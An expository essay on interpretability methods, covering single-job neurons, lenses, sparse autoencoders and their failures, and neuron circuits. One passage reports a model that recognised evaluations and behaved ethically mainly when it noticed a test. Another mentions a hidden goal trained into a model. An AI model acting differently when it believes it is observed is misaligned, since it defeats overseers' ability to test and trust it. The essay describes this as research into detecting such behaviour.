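The John neuron shows why it helps to look at a neuron's output. A researcher who sorted neurons by topic would call it polysemantic, because password crackers and evangelists have little in common, but one who sorted them by their contribution to the output would say it has a single function, promoting the name John. Goodfire's clustering could support either description, since the two subcircuits would presumably differ in their inputs to the neuron but share many of its downstream effects.

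Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's claim, and it comes from researchers outside Goodfire who used a quite different method. The finding also bears fairly directly on superposition. A neuron's output vector never changes, so if a network had packed John and broccoli into the same vector, the neuron would promote broccoli every time it promoted John, and such cases appear to be rare.

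However, this test only detects neurons that promote unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can only add its vector or subtract it, so one that promotes one concept on its positive pole and an unrelated concept on its negative pole would still pass. This doesn't contradict Cammarata, who counts poles separately, but "only 1% of neurons are polysemantic" is a different claim because it counts whole neurons.

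The J-lens could also miss some of the second concepts that neurons add. It has directions only for concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many names and most technical ideas, and its lists are noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, calls the lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and produce some false positives. In the reviewer's example, a model that splits numbers into digits probably still has a direction for twenty-two, but the lens can't find it because the number has no token of its own. If a neuron added both John and an idea that takes three words to express, the lens might well show only John, so the true share of mixed contributions could be above 1%.

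There is some evidence that false positives are less of a problem. A commenter on the review tested the lens on Qwen2.5-7B and reported that it performed at chance on control inputs with no hidden behaviour to detect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. They found that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, so they fit a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The 1% estimate is worth repeating with the improved lens.

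A second study of neuron weights points in a less comfortable direction. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a method called ROTATE, which splits a neuron into what they call vocabulary channels without running the model on any text. They project a neuron's weights onto the vocabulary, which gives a score for each token, and measure the kurtosis of the scores. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from all the rest:

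$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s-\bar{s})^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(s-\bar{s})^2]\right)^2}$$

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If ten tokens out of 128,000 shared one high score and the rest scored zero, the kurtosis would be about 12,800. Neurons that encode one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, so the method searches for rotations of the weights that maximize it. Each direction the method recovers is a channel.

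Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on Gemma-2-2B-it and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the John neuron. If one neuron's weights contain several readable channels, a single label may leave something out. That doesn't necessarily contradict Shone and Dunlap, since the channels could be related, like spellings of a name or kitchen items. The channels could also come from the neuron's input vectors, which need not match its output. Someone could settle this with fairly little effort by checking whether the channels are related in neurons that ROTATE splits.

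Shone and Dunlap's other two findings concern groups of neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which lets researchers compare neurons in different layers directly. This is compatible with the J-lens needing a separate matrix for each layer because representations change, since the meaning stays only roughly the same, and only across most layers. The J-lens also shows that the first and last layers behave differently from those in between.

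They also looked at how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms the old complaint that facts are spread across many neurons. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Someone who traced why a model named a particular apostle would find a long list of neurons, most of which made some sense. That is much better than a list of uninterpretable neurons, though a reader would still have to work out how they combined to give the answer.

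### How well descriptions predict neurons

AI agents would rely most on the third property, because they would work mainly from written descriptions. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons and describe them in writing, then tested whether a second model, the judge, could use the descriptions.

In the detection test, the judge reads a description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages, which are easy to reject. If a neuron is described as firing on Colorado, the judge needs to know little else about it to choose a passage about skiing near Denver over one about tax software. Passages about Utah, or about the Texas river also called the Colorado, would be a much better test. The earlier blind test in Cammarata's essay did use near misses, and few of them fired the neuron strongly. The descriptions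 therefore do have some precision, but the 95% figure doesn't measure it.

Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose the Colorado neuron fires in one of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag almost 5,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The judge's errors may be split differently, and if they are mostly missed firings, its flags are much more reliable. But anyone who wants to use descriptions to search a large amount of text needs to know the false alarm rate, which a single accuracy figure does not provide.

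The simulation test is harder. The judge has to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers switch the neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the simulated values in its place to see how much of the damage they repair. If $L$ is the loss in each condition, the score is

$$\frac{L_{off}-L_{simulated}}{L_{off}-L_{ceiling}}$$

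where the ceiling is the most that a restoration could achieve in the test. The simulations scored 73%.

This measure is more meaningful than the one in OpenAI's 2023 project because it counts an error only if the error makes the model's predictions worse. The 2023 project scored explanations on how much of the variation in activation they captured, so an error counted equally whether or not the model used the activation. However, the 73% is a share of the damage the test could repair, not of all the damage. If switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.10 on some texts, and the test could repair at most 0.08 of that increase, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 0.058, or 58% of the total.

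The test also replaces only one neuron with a simulation, so the rest of the network can probably compensate for a fair amount of error if the simulation is bad. To find out whether the descriptions together explain how the network produces a behaviour, someone would have to simulate a whole circuit of neurons at once, with each one receiving the simulated outputs of those before it. That would take a lot of compute, but it would be far more informative.

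In the third test, the judge used the description to write new texts. Some of these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that was vague, or that had picked up an accidental pattern in the corpus, would be unlikely to produce such texts. The test can show that a description names something the neuron responds to, but not that it names everything. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, for example, a text about Colorado could set a record without revealing the response to tornadoes.

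Feature visualization also relied on inputs that excite a neuron as much as possible, and Cammarata partly blames it for his misreading of the cat-and-car neuron. Goodfire's judge writes its texts from an explanation, so they do test that explanation, but the most extreme input may still be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to ordinary text.

All three tests are at their best when neurons fire strongly. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations on the positive side and below the 3rd percentile on the negative side. By definition, a neuron spends only about 6% of its time in those two ranges. The largest Gemma model, however, needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token. If the same percentiles applied there, at most 28% of the activations that the model needs could lie in the range where descriptions work best:

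$$\frac{6}{21.5}\approx 0.28$$

The rest would be middling activations, which are harder to describe. Descriptions wouldn't necessarily miss 72% of what the model does, because each middling activation may matter much less than a strong one. But the method may look better on Goodfire's unusually sparse model than it would on denser ones, so someone should run the simulation test on a large dense model.

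*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) gives another reason to look at the middle of the range. It reports that even neurons that stand out for a particular concept are consistently polysemantic, across several kinds of language model and many datasets. Different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, often in separate bell-shaped clusters with little overlap. A neuron might fire at around 8 for one concept and around 3 for another, and someone who studied only the top 3% would miss the second. Under recursive generalization, the second concept should usually be related to the first, as voyages and steam engines are for the Titanic neuron. Comparing the concepts in neighbouring ranges would therefore be a good test of both Cammarata's theory and Goodfire's descriptions.

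### Whether the choice of texts decides the result

Four days after Goodfire's second publication, testingthewaters (2026) published a friendly response to both, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Its objection is that every figure so far depends on the texts the researchers used. Researchers took up interpretability largely to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen yet, and a theory of neurons that works on familiar documents may help little with that.

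Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the explanation of a neuron can change when researchers switch to a different dataset. For example, a neuron that fires only on mentions of Colorado in news articles might respond to something else in computer code. Shone and Dunlap list this finding among the observations that drove the field away from studying neurons.

An agent can use random sampling to estimate an upper limit on how often a neuron does a hidden job. If it looks at 1,000 randomly chosen strong activations of the neuron and finds the same job every time, it can be about 95% confident that any other job accounts for less than 0.3% of the neuron's strong activations on similar text. This limit is 3 divided by the number of examples. The agent learns nothing about how often the other job would appear in kinds of text that its sample left out, which could include an attacker's prompts.

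testingthewaters proposes several kinds of text that would make a harder test:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- gibberish made of random words and phrases
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers give special emphasis in training
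- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

If a Colorado neuron fires unpredictably on gibberish, that may just show that the model has no good response to gibberish. Jailbreaks and patterns learned from the prompt seem much more important, because models respond to them sensibly, sometimes in ways that their developers badly want to prevent. Goodfire's input-writing test answers a small part of the objection, since its texts are new and activate neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. But the judge writes those texts to match the description, so they only test the kind of input that the researchers already know about.

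testingthewaters also suggests a simple standard for any explanation of what a model is doing: it should tell people more than they could learn by reading the prompt. The Colorado neuron would often fail. If the prompt mentions Colorado and the Colorado neuron fires, a reader has learned almost nothing. The John neuron does better, at least when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, because it reveals an answer that the model has not yet given.

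## How sparse autoencoders work and where they fall short

Cammarata wants researchers to stop depending on SAEs. How much they would lose by doing so depends on what SAEs do well. By October 2026, many people in the field had already lost confidence in SAEs for reasons unrelated to neurons.

### Taking activations apart

Researchers train an SAE on the activations at one point in a network, often the residual stream after a particular layer. For each token, the SAE turns the vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

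$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e)\qquad\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the columns together form the dictionary. Each number in $f$ gives the strength of one direction, or feature. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns at one, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking $f$ and stretching the columns. They don't specify which concepts the features should represent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features for a vector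 of 2,304 numbers and between 80 and 320 features active at a time.

A small example shows how this can undo superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network stores three concepts as directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0)\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. An SAE with the right dictionary reads and writes along exactly these directions, and we set its biases to zero. If only the first concept is present, then $x=v_1$ and the three dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so $f=(1,0,0)$ and the SAE returns $v_1$ exactly.

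If the first two concepts are both present, then $x=v_1+v_2$ and the dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. This gives $f=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, so the SAE finds the right concepts but at half their strength, because each cancels half of the other's signal. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but a concept on its own would then come out twice as strong as it should. If all three are present equally, they add up to zero and no method could recover them.

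So how often concepts occur together matters a great deal. If each of the three concepts is independently present on 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens with at least one concept have more than one. If each is independently present on half of all tokens, 57% do.

Sparsity also affects whether training finds the right dictionary. An SAE could rebuild every $x$ perfectly from the two neuron axes and their opposites, so minimising squared error alone need not recover the three concepts. But describing $v_2$ along the axes takes activations of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$, which add up to about 1.37, while a feature pointing along $v_2$ needs an activation of only 1. The penalty therefore favours the true directions when concepts occur alone. When the first two occur together, the activations add up to 2 along the true directions but still only about 1.37 along the axes, so frequent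 combinations push training towards the wrong dictionary.

As a side effect, the penalty makes every activation too small. For a single concept of strength 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=1-\lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this problem by limiting the number of active features instead of their total size. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

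### Naming the features and using them

A trained SAE has tens of thousands of unlabelled features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of labelling them, which closely resembles the automated labelling of neurons. A language model compares texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active and proposes a label. Researchers then check how well the label predicts the feature's activations on other texts.

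Someone who trusts the label can detect the concept by watching for the feature to fire, or use the feature to steer the model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) steers by fixing one feature at a chosen value, adding back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to rebuild so that nothing else changes, and passing the result to the rest of the network. In 2024 Anthropic raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in this way, and the chatbot brought the bridge into all its answers.

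### Where the dictionary goes wrong

The simplest fault of SAEs is that their reconstructions are incomplete. Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, estimates that SAEs explain about 80% of the variance in activations. The missing part has a large effect on the model's performance. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, it performed like a model trained with only about 10% as much computing power.

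Researchers who trace circuits through SAE features can partly remedy this by treating the leftover $x-\hat{x}$ as an extra part of the circuit, called an error node. If the error node is important, they know that the SAE has missed something relevant, although they don't know what.

Another fault is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. Suppose two kinds of legal text have directions 40 degrees apart. A single "legal text" feature halfway between them is 20 degrees from each, and leaves $\sin^2 20^\circ$, or about 12%, of the squared length unexplained. Two features remove that error, and the penalty barely rises because only one fires at a time. So training will split the concept if the dictionary has room, and a concept that the model stores along a curve could split into many pieces. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic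 found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096.

These pieces need not exist in the network itself, unlike the car neurons that Cammarata found splitting in larger networks. The number of pieces depends on the dictionary size the researcher picked, so it is hard to say how many concepts the model has.

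Feature absorption is more worrying for anyone who wants to use features as detectors. For example, a feature for words that start with E and a feature for elephants should both fire on the word "elephant". If their directions are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, they add $1+1=2$ to the penalty. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions produces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to fold "starts with E" into the elephant feature and leave the general feature inactive on that word. The general feature still looks accurate on most examples, so the gap isn't apparent from its label. Similarly, a feature for deception could fire on almost all kinds of deception but miss one that a narrower feature had absorbed.

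Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team say a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has made substantial progress on absorption. It trains nested dictionaries, so a small set of general features has to reconstruct the model's activations without the narrow ones.

The concepts an SAE finds also depend heavily on its training data, because the loss is averaged over tokens and a rare concept hardly affects it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with known contents. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common concepts could appear in 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in 1 in about 316,000. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size, and all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only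 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The test is severe because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference on any given concept is typically about 0.45, compared with a true signal of about 1. Real networks may well arrange their concepts so that they interfere less. The task was still possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common. BatchTopK, a close relative that lets the number of active features vary from token to token, recovered 3 out of 3,200 in that easier setting while still explaining about two-thirds of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations quite well without finding the right directions.

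In a real model, Smith and colleagues found that extra training on chat conversations made their SAEs better at spotting harmful requests to a chatbot. The SAEs still did worse than a much simpler method, but the extra training closed about half the gap. Two SAEs trained on the same data also learn different features if they start from different random values.

### Readable features from random networks

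In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether easily labeled features show that an SAE has found what a network learned. They replaced the weights of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on these networks, which had learned nothing. A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and used them to judge whether marked words in a text had really activated the feature.

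In many settings, particularly with larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word entered the network as fresh random noise every time it appeared.

The control suggests that readable features can come from the input words rather than from anything the network has learned. In a random network, a given word normally still enters as the same vector each time, and the random layers scramble that vector without destroying the information in it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday" even if the network has never learned what the word means. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly fired on one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth. In trained networks, features in the later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent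 more abstract ideas.

SAEs find something different in a trained network, but the standard score doesn't detect it. Garriga-Alonso blames the automatic labelling more than the SAEs. That seems partly right, but researchers had relied on those scores as evidence that SAEs worked.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test in 2026. They kept the language model intact and limited what the SAE could learn, either by freezing its encoder or decoder at random values or by holding each dictionary direction close to its random starting point. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

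The baseline that stays near its starting point can still learn quite a lot. Its directions only need a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, and a direction that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, the results show that a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence of a good dictionary.

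### Losing to simple baselines

An imperfect dictionary would be good enough in practice if it helped people do something they couldn't otherwise do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. Aryaman Arora and Chris Potts, who both worked on the paper, later criticised Cammarata's essay too.

One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The other task was to steer the model into working the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them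 made it zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs on both tasks, even though the concepts came from the published labels of the SAEs' own features.

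The last two rows help explain the poor detection result. When Wu and colleagues ignored the feature labels and chose whichever feature best separated some labelled examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the SAEs evidently had a usable feature for the concept, but the wrong feature had been labelled as the match. Still, a classifier that just counted words scored 0.914, so 0.917 isn't very impressive. Choosing features this way also did not improve steering.

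Jørgensen and Hansen tested SAE steering again in May 2026. They matched features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the forums, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA baseline from AxBench. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still worked better than SAE steering. This is good evidence that bad labels had made SAEs look worse at steering than they are. But the pipeline picks concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, so the results don't show how well SAEs would steer towards a concept that somebody else chose.

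Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similarly discouraging results on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features didn't beat ones trained on the raw activations, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

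### Google DeepMind changes course

The most influential doubts came from Google DeepMind, whose team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Smith and colleagues chose a task that SAEs ought to do well: recognising harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a linear probe would. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can use all the activations, so it might learn accidental patterns.

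Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on these jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some information the task required. In 2025 the team announced that it would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool.

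Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this wasn't really a test of SAEs, because even a flawless dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as it should. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a description of the model, but not a reason to use them as detectors. The team based its decision on several failures, including the results of Wu and Kantamneni and an unsuccessful attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

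In December 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Instead it would start from problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try the simplest methods first. The team regretted having judged its SAEs by how well they balanced reconstruction against sparsity, since nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

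Its main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved most ethically when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than the ordinary steering vector.

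Nanda's team moved away from SAEs because SAEs often did no better than methods that needed fewer resources. That reason doesn't depend on Cammarata's argument that networks are readable without SAEs. Researchers would have to compare readable neurons with those methods too.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues, who make the main defence of SAEs, accept most of these results. They point out that the failures come from tasks where someone names the concept in advance, such as detecting dogs or making a model more flattering. Anyone who can name a concept can also write a prompt about it or collect examples for a probe. SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows which concept matters, because they supply a long list of candidates.

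Suppose a researcher wants to know why some news headlines get more clicks than others. An SAE can turn each headline into a list of active features, and the researcher can then look for features that predict clicks and read their labels. One label might be "surprise", a familiar concept that the researcher may not have thought to measure. The same approach works on a language model. Researchers used features to see which concepts a model represented after writing the first line of a poem, and found that it was already planning ahead.

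Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work. If a researcher gets ten possible explanations from an SAE and nine are wrong, they can test all ten by other means and keep the correct one. Even Nanda's team calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", and cites their use in extracting a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

But SAEs should also be compared with simpler methods when researchers use them for discovery. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. Marks, who had helped run the hidden-goal exercise, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline for that exercise. An outside auditor may not have access to the training data.

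A search with an SAE also can't show that a model lacks a concept. An auditor who found a feature for sabotage would have a valuable lead, but finding none could mean that the model has no such concept or that the concept was too rare in the SAE's training data for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

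## What single-job neurons would change for sparse autoencoders

Neurons are another simple baseline for SAEs to beat, and they need no extra training because every model already has them. But researchers train dictionaries at several places in a transformer, and only the MLP layers have neurons, so if most neurons have one job, some dictionaries become unnecessary while others are almost unaffected.

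### Dictionaries trained on the neurons themselves

Single-job neurons would most reduce the usefulness of SAEs trained on the activations of an MLP layer's neurons, as in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model. If most neurons in a layer already have one job, an SAE can at best learn one feature per neuron, duplicating the neurons themselves.

Cammarata remarks that trying to untangle a network that isn't tangled can make it look tangled, and a sparse autoencoder could do this with just two neurons. Suppose one neuron fires on curves tilted at 30 degrees, the other fires on curves tilted at 45 degrees, and a curve in between fires both. The layer's activations are then $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$. As with the elephant feature, the sparsity penalty for $(1,1)$ is smaller with one combined feature ($\sqrt2$) than with two separate ones (2), so if the dictionary has room, training will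 add a third feature for the combination.

A researcher who studies the dictionary now finds three features in a layer of two neurons, including one feature spread across both neurons. This is the expected sign of superposition, even though the network contained only two readable neurons. TopK SAEs have the same problem, because one that allows only a single active feature can't describe $(1,1)$ using the two single-neuron features.

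Cammarata seems to have found something similar in practice. According to 高, Cammarata's SAE features responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons did. 高 suggests that the features researchers have celebrated for years may be mathematical artefacts of the SAE. That goes too far, because a dictionary that is too small will also have broad features.

The combination might also matter to the network. If a neuron in a later layer responded only to curves between 30 and 45 degrees, the third feature would correspond to something the network uses. An SAE can't distinguish the two cases, because its training ignores what later layers do with the activations.

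### Circuits without an error term

Researchers built transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, argued that SAE features are a poor tool for this because each one typically combines a very large number of neurons, and every neuron has its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the whole layer with a wider one in which few units fire at once. The replacement is imperfect, so the layer's true output is

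$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the transcoder got wrong. With neurons there is no such error:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,w_{out}^{(i)}$$

This equation is exact because it is how the layer computes its output. A circuit of 200 neurons still leaves out the others, which may matter. But a researcher can look up the omitted neurons, whereas $\varepsilon$ is just an unexplained vector left over from the transcoder.

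The usual objection to neuron circuits was that they would be far too large. Transluce tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first released in November 2025 and later presented at a machine learning conference. The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The team used 300 sentence pairs of each of four kinds to find a circuit, and 40 more to test it.

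They measured the model's performance $m$ as the score it gave the right verb minus the score it gave the wrong one. To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation, so that those neurons carried no information about the particular sentence. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m_{circuit}-m_{none}}{m_{full}-m_{none}}$$

where $m_{none}$ is the performance with every neuron fixed. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fixed model has no preference and the circuit manages 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. The team also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone. The same ratio should then be close to zero. If it isn't, the circuit has missed neurons that can do the job without it.

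Two changes made neurons competitive with SAEs. The first was to represent neurons by their activations. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector, which have no special meaning. Rotating the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change those coordinates completely without changing the model's answers. Neurons can't be rotated this way because Swish acts on each gate value separately. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates.

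The other change was a better way of choosing neurons. Both of the methods that Arora and colleagues tried give a neuron a score of roughly

$$(a-a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is its activation on one sentence of a pair and $a'$ its activation on the other. So a neuron scores highly if it responds differently to "parent" and "parents" and if that difference affects the choice of verb. The older method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

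The newer method, RelP, takes the gradient once, through a simplified copy of the model that freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and the sigmoid part of Swish at their values on the current sentence. A gated neuron still multiplies its gate and input values, and the gradient would give each of them full credit for the product, so RelP halves the credit. The team used the simplified copy only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

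With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each token where it matters. The gap between neurons and SAEs closed, even though the SAEs had some advantages. Their dictionaries had about 33,000 features per layer, compared with 14,336 neurons. SAE circuits could also include, as a single unit, the SAE's error, which contains everything the SAE failed to rebuild.

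This is strong evidence that a readable circuit doesn't require a dictionary, at least for a task as simple as subject-verb agreement, where the model mainly has to remember whether the subject was singular or plural. But the connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to exceed 80% faithfulness.

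Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step task in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had previously traced similar questions with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. Transluce's method found 257 important neurons, from which the team picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched Anthropic's categories. When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

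The steering results show that these neurons do roughly what their labels describe. But the team chose 9% of the neurons knowing what Anthropic had found, and the other 91% might have been harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated pipeline to group and describe the neurons. Using neurons can remove the transcoder's error, but researchers still have to make sense of hundreds of them.

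### The residual stream and attention

The case for dictionaries is much stronger in the residual stream, which has no neurons to read. Its individual coordinates don't help, for the reason Transluce's comparison with MLP outputs illustrated. To read the residual stream directly, researchers have to find meaningful directions in it, and an SAE is one way to do that.

They can get round this to some extent, because the residual stream is a sum. At any layer it consists of the token's original vector, the contributions of all earlier neurons and the outputs of earlier attention layers:

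$$r=e+\sum_i a_i\,w_{out}^{(i)}+\sum_h o_h$$

An attention output $o_h$ is in turn a weighted mixture of information from the residual streams of other tokens. A researcher who takes the attention weights as given can trace that information back to neurons as well. Transluce essentially did this by freezing the attention patterns.

But then the circuit can't explain why the model attended to those tokens. In the Dallas example, the neurons might explain what the model did with the word "Dallas" once attention had fetched it, but not why attention fetched that word rather than another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) addresses this in GPT-2 by training separate transcoders for a token's query and the other tokens' keys, which are matched to determine where the token attends. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, and readable MLP neurons don't replace any of them.

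A list of neuron contributions may also be too long to use. By the middle of a large model, many thousands of neurons have added something to the residual stream, and later layers respond only to the total. If many small contributions add up to "this person is a lawyer", an SAE might represent that as one feature, while a description in terms of neurons would include every contribution. If Linsefors is right about superposition in the residual stream, researchers could still need SAEs there even if they stopped using them for MLP neurons.

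The shared residual stream causes trouble even for someone who works only with neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, but its residual stream has only 5,120 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014. If 10,000 unrelated neurons fired equally strongly and their output vectors were random, their combined effect on a later neuron would typically be about 1.4 times that of one perfectly aligned neuron:

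$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.014\approx 1.4$$

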